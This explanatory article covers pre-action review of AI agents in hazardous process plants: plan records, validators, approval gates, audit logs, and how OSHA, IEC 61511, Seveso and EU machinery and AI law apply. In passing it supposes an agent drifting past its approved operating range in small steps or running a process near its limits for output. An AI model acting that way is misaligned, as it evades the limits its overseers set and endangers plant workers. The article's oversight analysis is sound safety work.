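# Transparency of planned actions by AI agents in safety-critical facilities

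## What it means to inspect an agent's action before it happens

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with limited step-by-step direction. In a chemical plant, power station or medicines factory, those actions can include opening a valve, starting a pump or raising a temperature, and a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment before anyone has time to correct it. Transparency of planned actions means that people or independent programs can examine an action before the agent takes it and reconstruct it afterwards.

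The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that there is no consensus on what "agent" means. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, while the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes them as acting without any need for human intervention. IMDA also draws a distinction that is more useful for a factory, between an agent's action-space, meaning what it has permission to do, and its autonomy, meaning how far it decides when and how to do it. An agent with permission to start every pump on a site has very little autonomy if a person must approve each start.

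A planned action is a specific change that an agent intends to make. A plan record is the document or data that describes the planned action, the reason and evidence for it, its expected effect, and how to undo it. In pre-execution review, a person or program examines the planned action before it can take effect. A validator is a program that does this review using set criteria. An approval gate is the point in the software where an action waits for approval or rejection.

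### The layers between a command and the plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the control loop as its basic unit. In a control loop, a sensor measures something, such as flow, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called a setpoint. The controller then sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor. Operators watch the loops on screens and adjust the setpoints. An agent is usually added at this level, where it acts somewhat like a second operator.

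*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) presents a simulated acetone plant with an explicit order of authority. Ordinary controllers calculate their outputs. An operator or agent can redirect them by changing permitted setpoints, altering the production rate or switching on standby equipment. An independent safety instrumented system overrides both, bringing equipment to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The physical equipment ultimately determines what happens, because a broken valve won't respond to any command.

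An agent in the simulation may set the reactor temperature between about 52 and 67 °C. At 75 °C the safety system cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling, and the agent cannot change that threshold or block the response. But if a fault holds a hydrogen vent to a fifth of its range, the gas stays in the reactor even when the safety system correctly orders the vent to open fully.

An agent's plans are worth reviewing even when a safety system stands behind it, partly because that system reacts only to predetermined thresholds and does not assess whether an action is sensible. Six of the eleven protective functions in the simulated plant shut the whole process down, so a foolish but permitted action can still be very expensive. Such an action can also make the plant less safe. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), points out that failures in ordinary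 controls place more demands on the protective systems, and each demand is another chance for protection to fail. The ordinary controls provide little reassurance, because HSE's *Functional safety* observes that companies normally design them to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents.

The same guidance divides operating limits, the documented range of conditions within which a facility may run a process, into normal limits, inside which the ordinary controls work, and wider safe limits, which protective trips defend. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) concludes, it seems rightly, that an agent should be treated as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller, and that any request outside its permitted range should fail before it reaches the hardware.

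### A plan record for one small change

This example and its figures are invented, but the paired feed pumps come from the *OperAItor* plant. A heated reactor takes 6.0 tonnes of liquid feed an hour from pump A, with an identical pump B on standby. At 14:05 the flow has fallen to 5.6 tonnes an hour although the feed valve is almost fully open, and pump A is vibrating. An agent proposes to start pump B and cut the feed by 10%. Its plan record might look like this:

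| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact commands | Lower the feed setpoint from 6.0 to 5.4 t/h over five minutes. Once the flow has stayed between 5.3 and 5.5 t/h for two minutes, run the changeover sequence, which starts pump B and stops pump A when B reaches full pressure. |
| Readings relied on | At 14:05: feed flow 5.6 t/h; feed valve 97% open; pump A vibration 6.1 mm/s, up from 2.8 yesterday; pump B available; reactor at 63 °C. |
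| Assumptions | Pump A is worn. The inlet filter that both pumps share is clear (no instrument measures it). |
| Predicted effect | Reactor temperature peaks at 65 °C and returns to 63 °C within 20 minutes. The high-temperature trip is at 75 °C. Output runs 10% below target until someone restores the feed. |
| Reason | Pump A may fail within hours, and a sudden loss of feed would overheat the reactor. Cutting the flow first lets the valve close into its working range, so the feed does not surge when pump B starts. |
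| Valid until | 14:15, or sooner if feed flow drops below 5.2 t/h or anyone takes pump B out of service. |
| How to undo it | Change back to pump A, then raise the setpoint to 6.0 t/h. Impossible once fitters have isolated pump A. |

Without the exact commands, the reviewer has only the phrase "start the standby pump and cut feed by 10%", which could describe several different actions. The new feed rate would be 5.4 tonnes an hour if the 10% is taken off the target, but about 5.0 if it is taken off the actual flow. The phrase also doesn't specify whether pump A keeps running or which change comes first. The order matters because the flow jumps if pump B starts while the valve is still 97% open.

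Some experimental evidence supports including the readings. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, setting a filling pump to 45% speed is safe when the pump door is locked but dangerous when it is unlocked. The models had to allow or deny each command. None could reliably tell the paired cases apart when given only the command and the safety rules. When the machine state was added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right.

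The first half of that result is really a matter of logic. A judge who sees identical text twice, and answers consistently, must be wrong once, and this holds for a human reviewer as much as for a model. The spread from 0 to 13 is the empirical part, and it is a warning that supplying the readings makes a correct decision possible without making it likely. (The test is small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and no command ran on a machine.)

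Assumptions are easy to leave out of the record, though they may be the most valuable part of it. A clogged inlet filter makes a pump lose flow and vibrate, just as wear does. If the filter is the problem, pump B will do no better than pump A. An operator who knows that nobody has cleaned the filter since spring could catch the error in seconds if the record states the agent's assumption that the filter is clear.

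Without a predicted effect, the reviewer has to work out the consequences alone, which is harder than checking each number against its permitted range. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is valid as a number but that the plant cannot reach because the cooling is already at full capacity. One way to obtain a prediction is to try the action first on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. A stated prediction is also useful after approval. If the reactor passes 65 °C, the agent has misunderstood something and someone should step in, well before the trip at 75 °C.

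The remaining fields matter for more ordinary reasons. Without the reason for the plan, a reviewer can judge whether it is harmless but cannot compare it with an alternative, such as sending a fitter to look at pump A. Without the expiry time, someone can come back from a break at 14:40 and approve a plan based on readings from 14:05. A reviewer also needs to know how to undo the plan to judge how much caution it deserves. This plan can no longer be undone once the fitters isolate pump A, and a reviewer could not tell this from the commands alone.

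### Plans, reasons, logs and permissions

An explanation states why the agent chose an action, and it fills the row marked "Reason" in the table. Anyone can check the stated action by comparing the commands in the record with those that reached the plant, but no instrument in the plant can confirm a claim about how the agent arrived at its choice. National cyber security agencies make a related distinction between transparency and explainability. A fluent reason can also do harm, because a busy reviewer may take "pump A is worn" as a finding and never consider the filter.

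People also confuse review before an action with the log kept after it, perhaps because the two can contain nearly the same fields. An audit log, called an audit trail in medicines rules, is a time-stamped record, protected against alteration, of what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided and what the plant did. Vyas and colleagues would log every proposal with the plant information the agent retrieved, the validator's verdict, the outcome and the identity of the model, which they consider non-negotiable for industrial use. Investigators can use the log to find out why a pump started, but reading it afterwards cannot prevent the start.

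Much of the general literature on agents doesn't clearly separate inspection before an action from inspection after it, because the difference often matters less in software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists approval before an action alongside a pattern in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. The second pattern works for a draft document, but nobody can undo a chemical release after inspecting it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible step as "notification rather than control", which seems right.

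A reviewer can approve a single step, a whole plan, or a range of actions. If the reviewer in the pump example approves only the feed cut, the agent must come back before it touches the pumps, and the reviewer will see the state of the plant at that point. Approving the whole plan removes that second review and relies on a forecast, because the changeover will happen in conditions that nobody has yet observed. This is why the record makes the changeover conditional on a steady flow. A facility could instead approve a range and let the agent move the feed between 5.4 and 6.0 tonnes an hour, but then nobody would see any particular change in advance.

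IMDA describes a similar spectrum, from a human who approves every step to one who only observes while the agent works, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Permission by range is already used on working equipment. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* (2026), which adjusts an industrial air-drying system, can change only listed settings, subject to absolute limits, limits on step size and on hourly and cumulative totals, and waiting times. Granting or widening such a range is itself a change to the plant, so it falls under management of change, the procedure by which facilities justify, review and authorise changes before making them.

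### Four conditions for a disclosed plan

Disclosing an agent's plan before it acts is useful only if the plan is complete and true, the reviewer can understand it in the time available, and the system carries out only what the reviewer approved. A facility can keep flawless records of its agent's plans without giving anyone control over the agent.

No document describes a whole plant, but the paired cases of Taukoor and colleagues suggest a workable test of whether a proposed record format is complete. Engineers can look for two plant states that would produce the same record but call for opposite decisions. If such a pair exists, the format lacks a field. This search can cover the hazards engineers already know about, but it will not find hazards that nobody has thought of.

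An agent's plan can contain false information even when the agent has made no mistake. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a reactor pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar and the safety system first acts at 4.0, so a display of 3.0 would mean a true pressure of 4.2. An agent that accurately copied the display into its record would dangerously mislead the reviewer. The simulated safety system avoids the error because it does not rely on the same measurement. A reviewer needs a similarly independent source, at least for the readings that determine the decision. There is no such source for checking the agent's stated reasons.

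A person reviewing an agent's plan can take in only so much. According to HSE, safety engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and even exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training supports a claim of no better than one in a hundred. These figures describe operators responding to a plant condition, so they apply only loosely to someone reading a plan. Still, it would be optimistic to expect approvals to be much more reliable, especially since *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review drops when requests come too often or under time pressure. Making a plan more complete also makes it harder to review, because each added field gives the reviewer more to read before the action is due.

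The last condition is that the approval gate must release the same commands that the reviewer saw, once, and only while the plan is valid. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which actions that need authorisation wait until the system has recorded an approval. The system also keeps the checked proposal with its evidence, so the proposal can later be compared with the commands that were released. The comparison should also cover what the equipment did, since a safety override or a jammed valve can prevent a command from having its intended effect. The air-drying agent's software writes each new setting and then reads it back, which at least confirms that the setting arrived.

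### Why fast control cannot wait for a person

Much of a plant cannot wait for a person to inspect each action. Control loops run continuously, with cycle times that NIST puts between milliseconds and minutes, and people may be unable to meet such timing reliably. The simulated acetone plant is slow by these standards, with eight controllers that each update once a minute. Even so, a person who approved every output would face 480 decisions an hour, or one every seven and a half seconds. A single loop that runs ten times a second would require 36,000 decisions an hour. Holding a command for review also affects the plant, because the valve stays where it was while the temperature keeps changing.

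Engineers review the valve controller, its settings and its limits in advance, and then let it run. Nobody reviews individual valve movements, whether or not AI is involved. An operator who approves a feed setpoint of 5.4 tonnes an hour has in effect approved every movement the valve will make to hold the feed at that rate.

Vyas and colleagues apply the same division to agents. Conventional controllers keep the fast loops, and the agent works at the slower supervisory level, where some decisions can take tens of seconds. That leaves time for an automatic check and for a person to review some actions, but not all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve each action in a long chain, and would place human decisions at defined points according to the risk and reversibility of the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight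 of Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that a person who sets constraints before the system runs is still exercising real oversight.

Whether that is true in a given plant depends on how good the limits are, and simple ones are probably not good enough. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that keeping every setpoint within its permitted range does not guarantee that the plant will stay within safe limits as it moves to those setpoints. The paired commands show the same weakness, since a fixed range for pump speed does not depend on whether the door is locked. Limits set in advance therefore need conditions on the state of the plant as well as numerical ranges. In the invented example, a facility might let the agent trim the feed by up to 10% without approval, as long as the reactor is below 65 °C and nobody is working on either pump. The changeover would still need approval, because it cannot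 be quickly reversed once the fitters isolate pump A. The reviewer would then mainly examine the figures in the permission, the evidence for them and the name of the person who signed it.

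## Written approval before a change in hazardous chemical plants

Chemical plants in the United States have worked under permissions of this kind since 1992. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, that year in response to a series of catastrophic chemical accidents around the world. The current text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The rule predates AI agents by decades, so applying it to one requires inference. It covers any process that holds a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable liquid like acetone. A full-size version of the simulated acetone plant would probably fall under it.

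### Five matters to settle before a change

An employer must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. These must address five matters before any change is made. Suppose engineers want to raise a reactor's upper operating limit from 67 to 70 °C to get more product. The technical basis is the evidence that the reaction and the vessel tolerate 70 °C. The effect on safety and health includes the smaller margin below the 75 °C trip, which leaves operators less time to react. The operating procedures must be changed from 67 to 70 °C wherever they give the limit. The time period for the change might be indefinite, or three weeks for a trial. The authorisation requirements determine who has to sign.

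A three-week trial goes through the same procedure as a permanent change. A non-mandatory appendix to the rule warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that without a monitored time limit they tend to become permanent.

The employer chooses who signs. The appendix suggests that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. No government official has to approve the change. Covered plants do not have to register with OSHA either, according to the agency's 2024 enforcement directive. *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) adopted that directive for Alaska.

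A change file contains more about the organisation than the plan record for the two pumps does, and less about the state of the plant at a given minute. It needs no exact commands or live readings, but the plan record has no field for the procedures that an action would make out of date or for the people who need to be told about it. The rule requires employers to inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

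The technical basis is the part of the procedure closest to an explanation. It is an engineering argument that any competent person can check, and its validity does not depend on how the proposer thought of the change. This suits an AI agent rather well, because a reviewer can test the argument without knowing whether it describes how the agent reached its proposal.

An agent could presumably draft much of this paperwork, but probably not the process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and with what consequences. Employers must have a team carry out this analysis and update it at least every five years. OSHA's directive does not count it as a team analysis if the team leader fills in the worksheets alone and then brings them to the team for review and recommendations, because the findings depend on people working through the hazards together. The directive addresses only human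 team leaders, but the same reasoning would apply if an agent drafted the analysis and the team only reviewed it.

### Limits, permits and restarts

Engineers can only recognise a change if someone has written down what is normal. The rule therefore requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must state the operating limits, the consequences of leaving them, and how to correct or avoid a deviation. Employers must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate.

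Under computerised control, operating instructions also need to describe the logic of the software, according to the appendix in eCFR, because operators may not otherwise be able to see it. The directive adds that flow charts and simplified diagrams can supplement written procedures but cannot replace them. Describing the logic looks hard for an agent, since nobody can write out how a language model picks a setpoint. A plant could describe the ranges the agent may use, the checks on its proposals and what happens when it fails, and this may be the most an inspector could reasonably expect.

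The hot work permit is the rule's closest equivalent to approval of a single planned action. The employer must issue one before anyone welds or cuts on or near a covered process. The permit must identify the object to be worked on, state the authorised dates, and document that fire precautions are already in place. An approval gate for an AI agent could similarly check the preconditions itself instead of accepting the agent's statement that they hold.

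A pre-startup safety review comes at the end of a larger change. Before hazardous chemicals enter new or significantly modified equipment, the employer must confirm that construction matches the design, procedures are adequate, training is complete and modified equipment has been through management of change. The directive that Keith adopted gives the example of a spare pump piped in parallel with an existing one. Adding the pump requires both the change procedure and the pre-startup review because it alters the piping diagrams. Pump B in the earlier example would have gone through both when the plant installed it. This suggests that switching to it years later is ordinary use of approved equipment, provided that the operating procedures describe the changeover.

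### Which records survive

Employers must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. They have to start within 48 hours, and the report must include the factors that contributed. The rule and the directive together set very different lifetimes for the various records:

| Record | How long the employer must keep it |
|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis | Life of the process |
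| Change to equipment or chemicals | Life of the process, as part of the plant's safety information |
| Change to procedures or practices | Until the next update of the hazard analysis, at most five years |
| Incident investigation report | Five years |
| Compliance audit | The two most recent reports |
| Hot work permit | Until the work is finished |

The table omits ordinary setpoint moves because the rule does not require plants to log them. A plant could therefore comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did on a given day. The duty to investigate gives the plant a practical reason to keep an audit log, but the rule does not specify what the log should contain or how to protect it from alteration.

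Audits are the main check on whether these procedures work. Employers must certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance, using at least one auditor who knows the process and who may be an employee. The directive sets no sample size, but employers may have to justify theirs statistically to an inspector. It also suggests auditing hot work permits before the plant discards them. The same practice would make sense for an AI agent's logs.

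### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

OSHA has not changed the substance of the rule. As of August 2026, the most recent amendment in the rule's published history dated from April 2019. A broader revision was on the long-term list in OSHA's September 2025 agenda, and the law firm Orr & Reno lists it there again in 2026. Placement on that list means the agency expects to take no new regulatory action within 12 months.

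The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is more active. Its Risk Management Program sets parallel rules for facilities that use certain toxic or flammable substances, and on 24 February it proposed bringing the programme back into line with OSHA's rule (Federal Register, 2026). According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the EPA would scale back workers' authority to stop work and either abolish the 2024 requirement for third-party audits or limit it to facilities with at least two reportable accidents in five years. The agency points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 requirements. That is a fair argument about conventional plants, but those years offer little evidence about plants run by AI agents, where an outside auditor might be the first person to compare an agent's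 permissions with its actions.

### Stricter rules for safety systems, and a European counterpart

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets stricter rules for the equipment it covers. Before anyone modifies such a system, including its program, the plant must analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation. If the analysis shows that the change could affect safety, engineers must return to the earliest design stage affected and repeat the work from there. The plant must also keep a record of the change, the reason for it, the hazards affected, the approvals and the tests.

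A bypass temporarily disables a protective function so that technicians can test or repair it. The standard permits the process to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has established that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk sufficiently. Although the standard was not written for AI agents, it follows that an agent may reasonably propose a bypass but should not be able to apply one.

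European law involves the authorities earlier than the American rule does. The Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires the operator of a hazardous site to review its safety documents, and to inform the authorities of any resulting updates, before any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations of 2015 impose similar duties. Handing control of a reactor's temperature to an agent might count as such a modification, though a single feed adjustment hardly would. If it did count, the regulator would learn about the agent before it started work.

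### Is each setpoint move a change?

Under the appendix, operators must have the flexibility to maintain safe operation within established parameters, and only operation outside them requires the written procedure. Without this limit, the appendix's definition of a change, read literally, would cover every action an agent takes. It includes any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions except a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

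An adjustment within the limits set by the operating procedures probably does not count as a change. If the procedures allow a feed of 4.5 to 6.5 tonnes an hour, the agent's cut from 6.0 to 5.4 would need no form. This holds only if the flexibility meant for a human operator extends to software doing the operator's job, which the rule does not confirm. A plant can avoid the doubt by putting the agent through the change procedure once, at installation, and writing its permitted ranges into the operating procedures. Installation seems to count as a change anyway, because the appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes and the directive requires the procedure when an employer reduces the number of people operating a process.

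Two official texts complicate this reading. The appendix also lists new production rates, and new operating conditions "to improve yield or quality", as sources of change in process technology. An old questionnaire from OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with strong safety records, checks whether a site ran the change procedure for each change in throughput since May 1992. Many plants would presumably want an agent to improve yield. The most plausible way to reconcile the texts is to treat a brief cut in rate within the written range as normal operation, and settling at a rate the designers never considered as a change. An agent can get from one to the other in half-degree steps, each too small for anyone to think it needed a form. A limit on cumulative movement, such as the air-drying agent has, would catch this drift.

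If the procedures set an upper limit of 67 °C and the agent plans to raise the temperature to 70 °C, the plant needs the full review, and the appendix makes no exception for a small or brief excursion. Bringing the temperature back within the limits may not need that review, because the procedures must already contain the steps for correcting a deviation. An agent that cuts the heating at 68 °C may therefore be following an approved instruction.

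However, the binding text requires the employer's procedure to address authorisation but does not state that a human must give it, so an employer might try to name a validator program as the approver. The appendix refers to an authorised person and to departmental approvals, which suggests that its drafters had people in mind, but the appendix is not binding.

The classification matters most for a new version of the agent's model. If the new version counted as a replacement in kind, the plant could swap models without any change procedure. It would also need no file to prove to an inspector that the swap was a replacement in kind, as OSHA (2006) confirmed in a letter about replacement parts. In an example from the directive that Keith adopted, a new gasket that meets the original specification is a replacement in kind, but one of a different material, shape or design is a change.

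A new model looks much more like the second gasket. It may connect to the plant in the same way and still make different decisions, as the models that Taukoor and colleagues tested did when given identical information. Nobody can list all the dangerous states of the plant for testing, so a supplier could make only a weak case that the specification is a set of tests and any model that passes them is equivalent. The reference to program revisions also favours treating the new version as a change, and the directive counts control systems that can affect the process as covered equipment. The plant would then have to keep the change record for the life of the process.

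A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may update it without telling the plant. Under the appendix, employers should establish ways to detect technical changes. For an agent, that would mean fixing the model version by contract and checking it in the software before each session. The agent's standing instructions would need the same controls, because editing one sentence can alter its behaviour as much as revising a program can.

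### The cost of a form for every move

If every move did count as a change, an agent would be useless. The pump plan in the earlier example expires after ten minutes, long before three departments could sign it. The volume would be just as bad. PolicyRisk (2026) reports a Labor Department estimate that the whole rule generates 1,026,883 responses a year and takes 2,269,066 hours, or about 2.2 hours per response. An agent that moved one setpoint every ten minutes would make some 52,600 moves a year. At 2.2 hours each, the forms would occupy nearly 60 people full-time. (The average covers many kinds of paperwork, so this indicates only the scale.)

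A plant can approve the limits once and let the agent work inside them, as the rule already allows operators to do. Under the appendix's advice for plants that make products in batches, one hazard analysis of a representative batch may cover many batches, as long as the ingredient ratios vary only slightly and the chemistry is documented for the full range. Engineers could approve an agent's range on the same terms, with evidence for the whole range and not just its midpoint.

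This reply seems right, but it makes safety depend more on the limits, which the employer writes. A company that wants to complete fewer forms has an incentive to set wide limits. The employer must document the consequences of operating outside them and carry out a hazard analysis, which restrains this somewhat, but neither requirement necessarily covers how an agent will operate within the limits. Human operators tend to stay near familiar settings, whereas an agent rewarded for output may keep the process near a limit all night. The approval should therefore specify both the limits and how long the agent may operate near them. It should also name the model version that the engineers tested, and lapse when that version changes.

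## The EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act

The American rule leaves the plant to decide what its agent may do, while European product law regulates the company that designs the machine or AI system. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. In July 2026, the digital omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those duties and exempted machinery from most of the AI Act.

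Of the two laws, only the Machinery Regulation expressly requires a machine to communicate what it is about to do and why. This duty is weaker than it appears, and it probably doesn't cover most of the agents a chemical plant would install.

### A duty to communicate planned actions

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet. Section 1.1.6 requires them, where relevant, to adapt certain machines to respond appropriately to people and to communicate planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner. It gives "what it is going to do and why" as examples of what to communicate. These examples cover the commands and the reason in the plan record for the two pumps, but not the readings, the assumptions, the predicted effect or how to undo the action.

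Section 1.1.6 is about ergonomics. It aims to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and communicating plans is one of seven principles that designers must take into account. Someone working beside a robot arm is calmer if they know where it will swing, even if they can't stop it. This ergonomic purpose may be why the section sets no minimum notice, gives nobody a right to refuse and does not require anyone to keep the message. A robot that displayed "turning left" half a second before it turned would arguably comply.

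The general principles at the start of the annex loosen the duty further. A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible. A supplier might rely on this second principle for the duty to explain why the machine will take an action, because it is hard to confirm that a language model's stated reason is the real one.

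The annex defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. This includes fitters but not passing visitors.

### Which machines the duty covers

The duty applies to machinery designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and intended to have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning after they leave the factory or, more broadly, any behaviour learned from training data.

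The narrow reading fits the text better. A recital in the text as originally published describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. The annex refers to a machine's learning phase and requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour.

On the narrow reading, an agent built on a language model is usually not self-evolving, because the model's parameters usually stay fixed between updates. This is so even if the agent's choices are much harder to predict than those of a simple machine that tunes itself. An agent that writes notes about past runs and consults them later changes its behaviour, so it would probably count as partially self-evolving. The wording therefore implies that the duty to communicate plans depends on whether the agent keeps notes, which would be strange.

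The product must also be machinery, which roughly means an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. A pump with its motor qualifies, and so does a group of machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole, but a bare tank does not. The regulation excludes research machinery for temporary use in laboratories, and machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

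Most plants will add agents to equipment they already own. The new regulation applies to such an addition only if it is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

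Software that chooses between pump A and pump B might well increase a risk, but it seems unlikely to require a new guard. This law would therefore probably never require the agent in the pump example to communicate its plans. This reasoning does not cover a company that buys a new machine with a learning agent built in, or one that builds such a machine for its own use, which the regulation treats as the manufacturer.

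### What "comprehensible" might mean

No official guidance yet explains "comprehensible". *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account of the Commission's official guide by the compliance software company IBF Solutions, reports that four draft chapters had come out by November 2026. They cover protection against corruption (tampering with software or data), seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines, but not section 1.1.6. The explanatory notes on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished, and the complete guide will not be binding.

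Other parts of Annex III help a little. Under section 1.7.1.1, the information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and easy to understand, and its volume must not overload the operator. Under the annex, symbols are preferable to words. Section 1.1.6 also requires designers to suit the interface to its likely users and to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration.

Together, these provisions suggest judging a message by whether the people who normally work with the machine would understand it in time, without having to watch for it. An arrow projected on the floor could meet this standard, while a page of reasoning from a language model would probably fail, even though it contains more information. The standard makes sense for avoiding a moving machine but is a poor fit for reviewing a chemical process, where the reviewer needs the detail. A manufacturer could test its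 messages on real operators, but section 1.1.6 does not require this. Whether operators do better when they see a machine's plans is a separate question that has to be answered by experiment.

### Older rules that come closer to approval

Some of the annex's general safety rules give people more control than the clause on planned actions. For example, if an operator at the controls cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the control system cannot prevent a start while someone is inside, the machine must give a sound or light warning before it starts. The warning need not explain why the machine is starting, but people must have time to leave the danger zone or prevent the start.

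Section 1.2.3 contains something like a default approval gate. A person must deliberately operate a control to start a machine, restart it after a stop, or significantly change its operating conditions. A machine in automatic mode may do all three without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

Agents will presumably run in automatic mode, so the manufacturer's risk assessment largely determines whether a person has to approve anything. A pump speed that is safe with the door locked can be dangerous with it unlocked, so a manufacturer that wants its agent to change pump speeds unattended would have to show that the machine itself prevents the dangerous combination.

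Section 1.2.1 adds limits that apply regardless of what the agent communicates. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

### Five years for software, one year for decisions

The same section requires the control system to keep a tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine's sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs safety functions, and keep it available for one year after collection. For a self-driving truck, this would include the data behind a decision not to brake for a person, but not normally the reason it chose one aisle over another.

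Eighteen months after an accident, an inspector could therefore find out which software version was running but not necessarily what the software had decided. Access is also limited, because both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The section gives an injured worker, or the plant's own investigators, no right to see them. A buyer who wants access should put it in the contract, though the word "exclusively" would still leave some doubt about what the manufacturer may share.

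Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration. These requirements would reveal an unannounced update to a model that runs on the machine, but probably not an update to a model on the supplier's servers, because the text refers to installed software.

### Who checks the machine?

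Annex I requires special assessment for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must take part in this assessment.

Notified bodies have agreed that when a machine contains an embedded system of this kind, they assess only that system and not the complete machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). An assessor could therefore examine the software that detects people without checking the screen that shows the machine's planned actions. For most machines, the manufacturer alone would declare that the screen complies.

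### When an agent is high-risk under the AI Act

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. It qualifies by product if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. It qualifies by use if its use is listed in Annex III of the act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* summarises point 2 of that annex as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

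Chemical plants and medicines factories are not on the list, though medicines factories have their own EU rules on audit trails. An agent in the acetone plant could still count as high-risk through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment, but an agent that its designers kept away from safety functions might not.

The outcome then depends on the definition of "safety component", which the omnibus rewrote in Article 3(14). It now covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property, and components intended to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

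Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Water-pressure monitoring is one example.

A production optimiser falls outside the high-risk category if its failure would only waste money. A provider may intend an agent to save money by moving pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap, but a malfunction might empty a water tower that the fire brigade relies on, which would bring the agent into the category. The recital supports leaving the agent out, because an agent that runs the pumps is part of how the network functions, whereas a pressure monitor only watches it. The articles are binding and recitals only guide their interpretation, so the agent should probably count as high-risk.

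The text does not settle whether to assume that the network's other safeguards work when judging what a failure would do. If they are assumed to work, a very capable agent could run on a well-protected network without any of the act's duties for high-risk systems applying. That is defensible if the only aim is to prevent injuries. However, it would leave out foolish but permitted actions that put repeated demands on the protective systems.

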